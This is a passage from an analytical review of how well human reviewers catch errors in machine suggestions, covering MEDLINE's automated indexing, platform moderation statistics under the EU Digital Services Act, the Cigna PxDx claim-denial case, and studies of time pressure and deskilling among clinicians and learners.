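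*Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 64 publications, gives a higher figure, stating that indexers used 70–80% of MTI's ten best suggestions. This would be the closest figure to an acceptance rate for MEDLINE, but it doesn't appear in the 2016 library report that the review cites for it.

### From first draft to full automation

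In 2011 the library began using MTI to draft the headings for 14 journals on which it did well. Normally an indexer assigned the headings and a senior colleague, called a reviser, checked them. For these journals, MTI replaced the indexer, and the reviser used the full article to add and delete headings. Demner-Fushman and Mork (2016), in *NLM Medical Text Indexer*, say that the scheme grew to cover 414 journals and almost 10% of annual indexing. They also describe a separate set of 51 journals for which MTI became the main indexer in 2015, with a person reviewing its work.

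For those 51 journals, the F1 score between MTI's headings and the finished records rose from 0.65 in 2014 to 0.86 after the change. Across all journals it barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.59. The library had added stricter filters for the 51 journals, so MTI's suggestions for them probably did improve. But the people who finished the records now started from MTI's list, which alone would raise the score, as it did for GPT-4 in Schroeder's experiment.

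The later stages show how much such a score can differ from accuracy. From 2017, the library ran a trial in which indexers reviewed every machine-indexed article for certain journals. They read only the title and abstract, so they had little chance of noticing anything the software had missed because it appeared only in the full text. The F1 score was about 0.88. In late 2019 the library began fully automatic indexing for eight journals, with people reviewing only a small sample, and the score for automatic indexing was about 0.99. Krithara and colleagues recognize this as a "false boost".

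A record that nobody reviews stays as the machine left it, so it counts as perfect agreement. Suppose reviewers look at one article in ten and their agreement with the machine is 0.875. The overall score is then roughly 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.875 = 0.9875, even though the software has not improved. With no review at all, the score would be 1. A rubber-stamping reviewer affects the score in the same way as having no reviewer, so agreement with reviewed records can't be used to detect rubber-stamping.

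The library extended automatic indexing to all MEDLINE journals in April 2022 because of a backlog and long delays. At the start of 2021, more than 576,000 articles were waiting for indexing, and articles indexed entirely by people took an average of 145 days. Automation cleared the backlog and cut the wait to less than a day. People, now called curators, check some records afterwards.

Automatic indexing was faster but missed many headings. The automatic version of MTI assigned seven or eight headings per article and found only 49% of those that human indexers had chosen, according to a presentation by the National Library of Medicine (2024). *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (2025), an outside check of records from early 2023, reached the conclusion in its title. Curators may easily overlook such omissions, as Levy's clinicians did.

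In 2024 the library switched to MTIX, a neural network trained on millions of earlier records. It assigns about 13 headings per article, including 72% of the headings that human indexers chose. Its overall F1 score against human indexing is 74%, compared with 58% for its predecessor, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024).

Human indexers don't score 100% against one another either. In 1983, Funk and Reid studied 760 articles that the library had accidentally indexed twice. The two versions had a consistency of 55%, as Mork and colleagues report, meaning that 55% of the headings chosen by either indexer were chosen by both. If H is this consistency, then

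F1 = 2H / (1 + H)

so 55% corresponds to an F1 of about 0.71. MTIX now agrees with human indexers about as well as two indexers agreed with each other in 1983, although MeSH has changed a lot since then and the two figures don't cover exactly the same kinds of heading. The human records used for comparison may also owe something to the older software, since indexers could consult its suggestions for many of those articles.

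### Do a third of the records need correcting?

Giustini and colleagues conclude that human curation "remains necessary for approximately one-third of records", to correct inaccuracies and add missed concepts. The figure comes from the NLM Technical Bulletin, which announced in 2024 that roughly one-third of automatically indexed articles would receive human curation. It is the share of articles the library planned to check, not the share found to be faulty.

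The library chose which articles to check mainly by how much they matter to people searching for them. Curators look at clinical trials, systematic reviews and articles about genes or proteins, among others. They check one-third of articles, but that share doesn't show how often they change the records. The other two-thirds may contain errors. The National Library of Medicine's *Supplemental Q&A from NLM Office Hours* (2024) describes MTIX as weaker on psychology, sociology, policy and research methods, which the announcement doesn't single out for curation.

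Better evidence comes from a small test that the National Library of Medicine described in its presentation. It ran MTIX on 185 articles that people had already indexed, then asked indexers to judge each difference with the full article at hand. They judged only 12% of the machine's extra headings wrong, about a quarter partly correct, and almost two-thirds as good as or better than something in the original record. The machine's omissions were more serious, because almost two-thirds of the headings it missed should have been included.

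The library used these results to estimate that about 90% of MTIX's headings are right, instead of the 76% that a plain comparison with human records gives. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, since a different heading isn't always a worse one. But this was dependent review, because the indexers could see that the machine had proposed the headings they were judging. If they let through half of the wrong ones, in line with the Swedish rule of thumb, the share of extra headings that are wrong would be 24% instead of 12%. A fairer test would have mixed the machine's extra headings with those that only the human indexer had chosen, and hidden which was which. Nobody rechecked the headings on which person and machine agreed, so the actual test would also have missed any mistake they shared.

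Some indexing errors are obvious once somebody checks. In *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, Wilson screened 1,705 automatically indexed records with the heading "Malus", the scientific name for apple trees. Giustini and colleagues report that in 135 of them (8%), the article used "apple" figuratively or as part of a name or term. Their review attributes the errors to MTIX, but Wilson's sample covers automatic indexing in general, so some of the records may come from the older program, which matched words much more literally. The 8% is also a poor guide to MEDLINE as a whole, because it covers a single word that is unusually easy to misindex.

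The published evidence doesn't show whether curators reviewed those 135 records before Wilson found them. For the older program, the library kept a list of headings that metaphors could trigger by mistake, and curators reviewed every article that received one. If "Malus" was on the list, curators saw errors that any reader of the abstract could spot and left them in place. If it wasn't, probably nobody looked, and the problem calls for a different remedy.

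### Suggestions in library catalogs

Projects to suggest headings for books have so far mostly measured the software's accuracy. The Library of Congress tested several models on about 23,000 ebooks, comparing their output with existing catalog records. The models did much better on titles and authors than on subjects. The National Library of Finland's Annif, a free program that several other libraries have tried, learns from existing records and proposes subjects from a fixed vocabulary. Its developers usually score it against subjects that librarians have already assigned. These tests estimate how many suggestions will be wrong, but they don't show what catalogers do with those suggestions.

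Research on "acceptance" can be misleading here because the word can mean either willingness to use a tool or agreement with its individual suggestions. Jim Hahn's study of catalogers and machine-suggested subjects is about willingness to use the technology. Many MEDLINE indexers liked their tool but still doubted its headings, so willingness reveals little about individual decisions.

OCLC is better placed to calculate an ordinary acceptance rate because it already collects catalogers' choices. But those choices are ambiguous, because a cataloger might have chosen an inserted heading without the suggestion, and an unticked heading may be either wrong or correct but unnecessary.

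To find out how many errors reviewers miss, a library needs the machine's original suggestion, the final record, and a label from somebody who saw neither. The Swedish auditors had the equivalent of all three. MEDLINE and OCLC can get the first two from their logs, but they have to pay someone to do the work again to get the third.

Because indexers differ so much, each item needs two blind labels and someone to settle the disagreements. The work is slow, but the sample needn't be large. In 2015, indexing an article for MEDLINE cost about $9.40 on average. At that price, having two people blindly index 500 articles that curators had already checked would cost $9,400, plus the cost of settling disagreements. If 10% of MTIX's headings are wrong, as the library estimates, those articles would have had about 650 wrong headings before the curators checked them. That is enough to measure the share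 of errors the curators caught to within about five percentage points.

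## Platform records and moderators' accounts of content moderation

Large social media platforms already do much of the checking that MEDLINE would have to pay for. Users appeal decisions, second reviewers examine the appeals, and staff audit samples. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish moderation figures twice a year. These figures don't show how often moderators catch a machine's mistakes, partly because software now makes most removal decisions without a moderator.

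### From upload to audit

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU from January to June 2025, describes how Facebook's software handles new posts that may break the rules. Matching software removes near-identical copies of material that Meta has already banned. For other posts, an AI classifier may do nothing, show the post to fewer people, remove it or send it to a human reviewer.

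If the software removes the post by itself, no employee sees the decision, and only the user can disagree with it. Platforms must give the user a reason and file a copy in a public EU database. In one entry, the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* for a video posted in May 2026, the platform told the user that it had used automation both to detect the violation and to make the decision.

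Before Meta launches a new moderation tool, it runs the tool without letting it act, and reviewers assess what it would have done. After launch, the company tracks how many users appeal and how often they win, and engineers may investigate if the numbers look abnormal.

Posts that the software doesn't decide on go into the same queue as posts that users have reported. Meta doesn't mention a verdict or score on the reviewer's screen in its description of the queue, but reviewers know that each post was flagged by a user or the software. Agreeing with the flag takes slightly more work than dismissing it, because a reviewer who finds a violation must also record which policy the post broke. Meta trains its classifiers on these labels, so a reviewer who confirms a classifier's mistake may make the classifiers more likely to repeat it.

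Users can ask for another review if the reviewer removes their post or rejects their report. This is usually dependent review, because an appeal against a removal reveals the first decision. The second reviewer also shares the platform's policy, training and tools with the first, as three Meta employees point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026). If their training explains a policy incorrectly, both reviewers are likely to misread it.

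Meta audits random samples of decisions by both software and reviewers. A reviewer's decision counts against the reviewer as an error if the auditor would have decided differently. As with library records, these audits could produce a catch rate only if the auditors labeled the posts blind.

### Volumes and error rates

Facebook removed 23.8 million posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, and software alone removed 81% of them. Nearly half of all removals were spam. Without spam, the automated share falls to 66%, and it varies widely between policies:

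| Policy | Posts removed | Removed by software alone | Complaints | Posts restored, as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 120,055 | 16% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 312,166 | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 197,216 | 12% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 396,344 | 55% |
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% | 389,031 | 27% |
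| All policies | 23,800,120 | 81% | 2,253,559 | 35% |

Meta restored a smaller share of posts under the three policies where people made more of the decisions. People may have made fewer mistakes than the software, or second reviewers may be more reluctant to overrule a colleague than a classifier. Reviewers may also find it easier to agree that a photo contains no nudity than that a remark isn't bullying. The shares are approximate because some restorations followed complaints from an earlier period.

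TikTok relies on automation even more. It removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review (Social Media Today). In the previous six months, it removed about 112 million and stated that 97.6% of its automated decisions were correct (Social Media Today), which implies roughly 2.5 million wrong removals in that period.

A year earlier, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) had reported fewer removals, 27.8 million, and a higher accuracy, 99.2%. The EU introduced a standard reporting template in July 2025, so the fourfold increase in removals is probably due more to a change in counting than to a change in what people posted.

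The template also requires platforms to report the precision and recall of their automated moderation. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. TikTok reported a recall (the share of violating posts that the software found) of 94%, while Facebook reported a recall of 52% and a precision of 96%. If Facebook's recall figure is right, its software missed almost half of the violations Facebook counted, which only users' reports or human reviewers could catch.

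YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' videos and 99.96% for advertisements. Trujillo and colleagues doubt that such figures are comparable. They found that platforms' reports often contradict the EU's database of moderation decisions. Facebook reports extensive automated moderation, but marked none of its decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as free of automation, although it made them on the day the post appeared. An outsider therefore can't reliably tell how many decisions involved a person.

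Small worldwide percentages can represent many mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* states that the company removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted that quarter. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, it removed less than 0.1% by mistake. But 0.1% of 100 billion items is 100 million, and the two limits are compatible with one removal in ten being wrong. Meta also reported that false positives more than doubled in the last quarter of 2025.

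### Reversals and missed errors

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them. This percentage measures neither how often human reviewers catch machine errors nor how often the machines make them.

Suppose software removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 200 of the wrong removals and 100 of the correct ones. The appeal reviewers restore 90 of the 200 and none of the 100. The reversal rate is then 90 out of 300, or 30%, while the software's error rate is 10%. The reviewers' catch rate is 45% on the wrong removals they review, but the appeals process corrects only 9% of all wrong removals.

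If the reviewers became careless and restored only 30 posts, the reversal rate would fall to 10%. A manager could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the software. The rate would also fall if more people whose posts had broken the rules appealed.

In its report for early 2025, Meta uses reversals as its indicator of accuracy. Its "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed, was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For posts on Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The rate for every language was above the overall figure, probably because that figure also includes other actions, such as closing fake accounts. Meta acknowledges that not every post it restored had been removed in error, and that it doesn't restore all those that were.

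Agarwal and colleagues propose a better use for these counts. Whoever appeals, each genuine reversal is one wrong removal, so reversals set a minimum:

wrong removals ≥ (1 − e) × reversals

Here e is the share of reversals that were not real corrections, for example because the policy had changed or the second reviewer was mistaken. In their example, a platform reverses 47,000 of a million removals. Its target was for at most 3% of removals to be wrong, so it missed the target unless e is more than 36%. A low number of reversals does not show that a platform met its target, because it can keep the number low by refusing appeals.

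Reinstatement rates can test a platform's reported error rates only if both cover the same decisions. TikTok reinstated 8.4 million of the 175 million videos it removed worldwide in late 2025, or 4.8%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is twice the 2.4% error rate implied by TikTok's European report, but it doesn't refute the European figure, which covers only automated decisions in the EU. Agarwal and colleagues note that the Act doesn't define accuracy or require a target set in advance. A platform may define accuracy as the share of decisions that are not overturned on appeal, and then rejecting more appeals would improve its score.

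Users who lose an appeal can turn to an outside body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, takes disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Internal reviewers had therefore probably let many errors stand. But the bodies reviewed only about 1,800 disputes, and people who take a dispute that far probably have stronger cases than most.

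Complaints about posts that stayed up succeed less often. Facebook users made 1.9 million such complaints in early 2025, and Meta removed about 190,000 posts as a result. Nobody receives a notice when a platform leaves a harmful post up, so many of these errors never reach a second reviewer.

### What the Act requires of a human reviewer

Article 20 of the Act gives users at least six months to complain about a decision. Platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The rule doesn't cover the original decision, which software can make alone.

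The wording leaves open how much the staff must do. The reference to supervision could allow software to settle most complaints while staff monitor the results and decide the uncertain ones. But the ban on purely automated decisions seems to apply to each complaint, which suggests that a person has to look at every one. The digital rights group EFF wants human moderators to evaluate and decide all appeals. Even then, a moderator could approve whatever the software recommends, an arrangement legal scholars call "quasi-automation".

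The same problem arose earlier in European data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Under regulators' guidance, a token human gesture doesn't take a decision outside this rule; the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. If courts read the Digital Services Act in the same way, a platform whose moderators nearly always follow the software's recommendation might be in breach, even if a person formally makes each decision.

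A reviewer who nearly always agrees with the software may still be reviewing carefully, as the acceptance rates in earlier examples show, so a court would need to know what happened when the software was wrong. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argued in 2024 that the most relevant purposes of human involvement under the Act are improving the system and giving users decisions they can understand. They saw less need for a person whose only role is to take responsibility, because the Act already has rules on liability and oversight. On their view, a reviewer who never corrects anything would serve little purpose.

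The published figures don't show whether Meta's reviewers do more than this. Half of all complaints about Facebook and Instagram get a decision within 0.9 hours, but this includes time in the queue, and a reviewer may have spent seconds or minutes on the post. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the Commission provisionally found that Meta's appeals process doesn't comply with the Act, partly because users apparently couldn't add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Meta denied breaching the law. If the Commission is right, the second reviewer often has no more information than the first.

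### The Oversight Board's cases

The Oversight Board is an independent body that rules on selected decisions by Meta. In *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, it concludes that machines now make most moderation decisions, that their speed leaves little opportunity for human oversight, and that automation amplifies human error. The Board accepts that platforms of this size need automation, and its criticism mostly concerns how automation handles context. In one early case, software removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, although Meta's rules allow them in such posts. Meta then improved its detection of these posts. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

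Human reviewers don't always correct the software's mistakes. In August 2021, an Indigenous artist in North America posted a picture on Facebook of a wampum belt, a form of woven beadwork. The post included the work's title, "Kill the Indian / Save the Man", a reference to the forced assimilation of Indigenous children. Software flagged the post as possible hate speech. A reviewer agreed and removed it, and when the artist appealed, a second reviewer upheld the removal. Meta restored the post and called the removal an error only after the Oversight Board had selected the case.

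Both reviewers may have deferred to what came before, or each may have seen the violent phrase and missed the post's meaning. Showing the post to other reviewers without the flag would have helped Meta find out which.

A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to the bank of images that Meta's matching software automatically removes. The software then took down copies from many accounts. Reviewers sided with 98% of the 215 users who appealed, but nobody used those decisions to correct the bank, so the software kept removing the cartoon until the Board took up the case.

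Moderators also overrule machines. In 2023, Meta's software flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times as possible incitement. One reviewer found a violation and another found none. Meta's policy experts and the Oversight Board agreed that there was no violation.

### Moderators on speed and scores

Some moderators say they have little time to judge each post. In 2019 the journalist Casey Newton reported for The Verge on a site in Phoenix where the contractor Cognizant reviewed posts for Facebook. A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel spent less than 30 seconds on each item and handled up to 400 a day. Removing a post for the wrong reason counted as a mistake, even if the post deserved removal.

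Each week a colleague rechecked 50 or 60 of Miguel's decisions, and Facebook rechecked some of those. The target was 95% accuracy, though the site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. On 50 checked posts, three disagreements put a moderator below the target. Miguel thought the score was meaningless because it measured only agreement. If he and the auditor both let through an obvious offer of cocaine, the decision counted as correct.

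A score like this rewards moderators for predicting what the auditor will think. If auditors tend to agree with the software, a moderator who is confident the software is wrong still takes a risk by overruling it. Nobody has published data showing whether auditors do tend to agree with it.

TikTok's moderators have made similar complaints about speed. In a lawsuit filed in December 2021, Candie Frazier, who worked for the contractor Telus International, alleged that she had to watch between three and ten videos at once, with new ones loading at least every 25 seconds. Telus said the allegations were inconsistent with its policies and practices. TikTok declined to discuss the lawsuit but said it tries to provide a caring workplace.

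Ellen Silver, then a vice president at Facebook, had already written in 2018 that reviewers didn't have to get through a set number of posts. She said the company had guidelines for how long different kinds of post should take, which it used to plan staffing, and that it encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed. Both accounts could be true, because a contractor can turn a client's planning guideline into a target for its own staff. Both are also several years old, and software has since taken over many of the simplest decisions, so moderators may now work at a different pace.

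### Fewer moderators, and the case for automation

Platforms have cut their moderation staff in Europe. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in its October 2024 figures and 3,738 in its report for the first half of 2026, a fall of 41%, although the latest number is 64 higher than the previous one (Social Media Today). Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in its March 2026 report to about 5,900 in the next one (Social Media Today). The companies say automation is more accurate, and TikTok cites its 97.6% figure for the software's decisions as evidence. The companies publish no comparable figure for what moderators catch.

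One good reason to let machines do much of this work is the moderators' own welfare. Some moderators see the job as a way to protect others. Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Replacing Online Moderators, But It’s Bad at the Job* (2025) describes one, under the name Kevin, who wanted to spare people Boko Haram videos like those that had reminded him of violence he saw as a child in Nigeria. Someone has to watch such videos to remove them, but software can recognize a known video without showing it to anyone. Interviews with 16 Reddit moderators, summarized in *Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics* (2024), found that the site's automatic moderation tool greatly reduced their workload and emotional strain but also created new problems.

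Machines could also make decisions more consistent. *Venire* (Koshy, 2024) notes that moderators in online communities disagree with one another at "modest, but concerning rates". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote in 2018 that the company's reviewers made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases for some types of content. Two people who post the same joke shouldn't get different results because different moderators saw it, and a matching program will treat both posts the same way.

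An automated system will repeat the same decision even when it is wrong, as it did with the Colombian cartoon. EFF cites leaked Meta documents showing that algorithms meant to detect terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77% of the time. When human moderators disagree about such posts, at least some of their decisions are correct, and the disagreement gives the platform a reason to review them again.

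## Studies of workload and loss of skill

Organizations usually introduce machine suggestions so that each person can handle more items. The faster pace could leave reviewers too little time to check, and over months or years they could lose the skill to recognize a wrong label. An experiment lasting under an hour can test the effect of a time limit but not of a year of relying on suggestions, so the best evidence on lost skill comes from hospitals.

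### Working against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes and earned half a point for each inferior medicine they chose. Half saw a clock that allowed 60 seconds per alien and turned red when the time ran out, although they could still continue.

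| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Score with AI recommendations | 77% | 74% |
| Seconds per alien with AI | 76 | 41 |
| Inferior or wrong recommendations followed | 41% | 59% |

With the timer, a person using the AI could treat about 29 aliens instead of 16 in 20 minutes, and the average score fell by only three percentage points. But people also followed far more of the AI's poor recommendations, a change the average score barely reflects.

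Some of this extra deference was sensible. People working alone under the timer scored 51%, while the AI's recommendations alone would have scored 70%, so following the AI made more sense with the timer than without it. The 59% also isn't quite an undercorrection rate, because it includes inferior medicines that would still have worked.

In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. They followed poor recommendations 56% of the time with the timer and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. After one timed block, people kept working at the faster pace when the timer was gone. Practice may explain this, but if they had formed a habit of working fast, a hospital that rushes its coders through a backlog can't assume they will slow down afterwards.

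Professionals under time pressure also rely more on the machine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate about 7% of the time. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it did make the resulting errors larger.

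Researchers often measure the pull of advice as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Using a statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate counted for almost as much as the expert's own in the final estimate, and for more when time was short. With equal weights, an expert who first said 40% and then saw the AI's 60% would settle on 50%. They call this anchoring, but also cite research suggesting that moving about halfway toward good independent advice is generally rational. The experts' overall accuracy improved with the AI, so much of the movement was probably justified.

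Time pressure doesn't always increase reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered before seeing the AI's answer, and those with less time to reconsider usually relied on the AI less. Perhaps hurried people keep whichever answer came first, which in most review work is the machine's.

Volume can also wear people down through repetition. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two reasons why clinicians might override so many computer warnings, either because they have too much to do or because they have seen the same warning too often. Halving a coder's queue might solve the first problem, but it wouldn't make the coder check more carefully a suggestion they have already approved 500 times. Accepting the machine's label may be how a tired reviewer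 gets to the next item fastest, as dismissing its warning is for a tired clinician.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna is the best-known case in which the speed of review is the evidence of rubber-stamping. Its PxDx software (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks whether Cigna considers the billed test or treatment necessary for the patient's diagnosis. If so, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the software proposes a denial, which a company doctor has to sign.

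In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took about 10 seconds to submit 50 denials at a time. Another doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each, or about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, at one minute each. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had handled.

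Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. A few months later, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, not AI or an algorithm, and pointed out that patients had already received their treatment. In a longer reply, Cigna said it uses the process for only about 50 low-cost procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims involved, and has doctors review those with mismatched codes. A doctor can sign the software's output without checking it, whether or not the software counts as AI.

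Policyholders sued Cigna in federal court in 2023. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the policyholders' claim for unpaid benefits but let some of them pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. According to Courthouse News, the judge said that an arrangement in which "a medical director pushes the button" was contrary to the plain language of the plan. But a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish how the doctors worked.

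The case was still some way from trial in August 2026. Both sides had produced most of their documents, and their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed a timetable from late October to March 2027 for arguing whether the case can proceed as a class action. A similar lawsuit in Connecticut shares witnesses with this one.

### What decision times can prove

A short average time puts a ceiling on how much checking can have happened. If a real check takes at least m seconds and reviewers average T seconds per item, then

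share of items checked ≤ T / m

because checking a larger share would take more time than the reviewers spent on the whole queue. If checking a claim means opening the patient's file, and this takes at least 30 seconds, doctors who averaged 1.2 seconds can have checked no more than 4% of claims. If it means glancing at two codes and the name of a policy, which might take 4 seconds, the limit is 30%.

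The dispute therefore depends partly on what a check has to include. Cigna's description covers only information submitted with the claim, and the software had already compared the codes. A doctor who repeats that comparison might notice a software fault but won't find a good reason for the test if that reason isn't on the bill. Even if all the denials were correct under Cigna's policy, signing them without looking at anything that could change the decision would still be rubber-stamping.

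But more time doesn't guarantee a better decision. ProPublica describes the case of Nick van Terheyden, a physician with persistent bone pain. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor evidently considered his history and upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then ruled that the test had been necessary.

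Short review times can also be misleading. A moderator can recognize a notorious photo in a second, and a coder who sees "no pneumonia" highlighted needs little longer to reject the pneumonia code. Software may record the time between clicks instead of the time spent reading. A doctor who studied a list of 50 claims for ten minutes and then approved them all at once might appear to have spent almost no time on each. An investigator needs to know what was on the screen, when timing began, and whether the reviewer opened anything else.

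Long review times are poor evidence that a check worked. In Beck's study, annotators spent as long on the emissions tables they got wrong as on those they got right. Swaroop and colleagues report that in Levy's study of medical notes, clinicians spent more time on terms with wrong suggestions than on terms with right ones, but were less accurate on them.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most direct evidence that professionals may get worse at working alone comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. An adenoma is a growth that can become cancer.

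In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of patients in whom the endoscopists found adenomas fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

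The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. The review points out that a trend over time, a different mix of patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The mix might well have changed, because once AI was introduced, patients who had AI-assisted examinations were left out of the comparison. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for recorded differences. Workload is another possible explanation, because if the centers also became busier, hurried doctors could have missed more adenomas without losing any skill.

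A later Norwegian trial didn't find a similar decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. Three of them had lower rates at the end than at the start, and three had higher ones. The results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, so the trial makes a large lasting loss unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

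The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may decline during use and recover later. The Polish endoscopists may instead have kept their skill but got used to searching less actively. An earlier study found that people's eyes traveled less when the software was on.

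The Polish arrangement is more relevant to review work because a coder has to catch the software's errors while using it every day. A skill that returns after the hospital switches the software off is useful in an outage, but it doesn't help the coder review charts while the software is running.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection didn't decline over three years of AI use. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But over three years, ordinary experience could have improved performance enough to hide a loss caused by the software.

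### Taking the help away

Experiments that assign people at random can separate the effect of assistance from the effects of patients and seasons. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. In the first, crowdworkers solved 12 fraction problems, and some of them had an AI model that would give them the answer on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set everyone three more problems. The group that had had access to the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for the group that had worked alone.

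This comparison was somewhat unfair because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers. A second experiment instead excluded people based on an unaided test at the start. The gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people also did worse after losing the AI.

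How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. But people chose how to use it, and those who said they hadn't used it at all scored 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had access. The groups therefore probably differed in ability or motivation from the start.

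The experiments are better evidence that ready answers discourage practice and effort than that those answers destroy an existing skill. Fifteen minutes of fractions can't erase what people learned at school. The people who worked alone had also practiced on the earlier problems, which may explain part of the gap. Participants were paid the same however many problems they solved, so they had less reason to persist than a coder whose work an auditor may check.

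That is a greater concern for beginners, who still have to acquire the skill. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students who practiced math with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor them reduced the harm.

In colonoscopy, the evidence on beginners is more encouraging but limited. The seven less experienced endoscopists in the Norwegian trial found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. But the three with the lowest rates at the start each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the endoscopists, the lasting gain almost disappeared. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned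 with AI later performed better without it. The study included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

### Catalogers, coders and moderators

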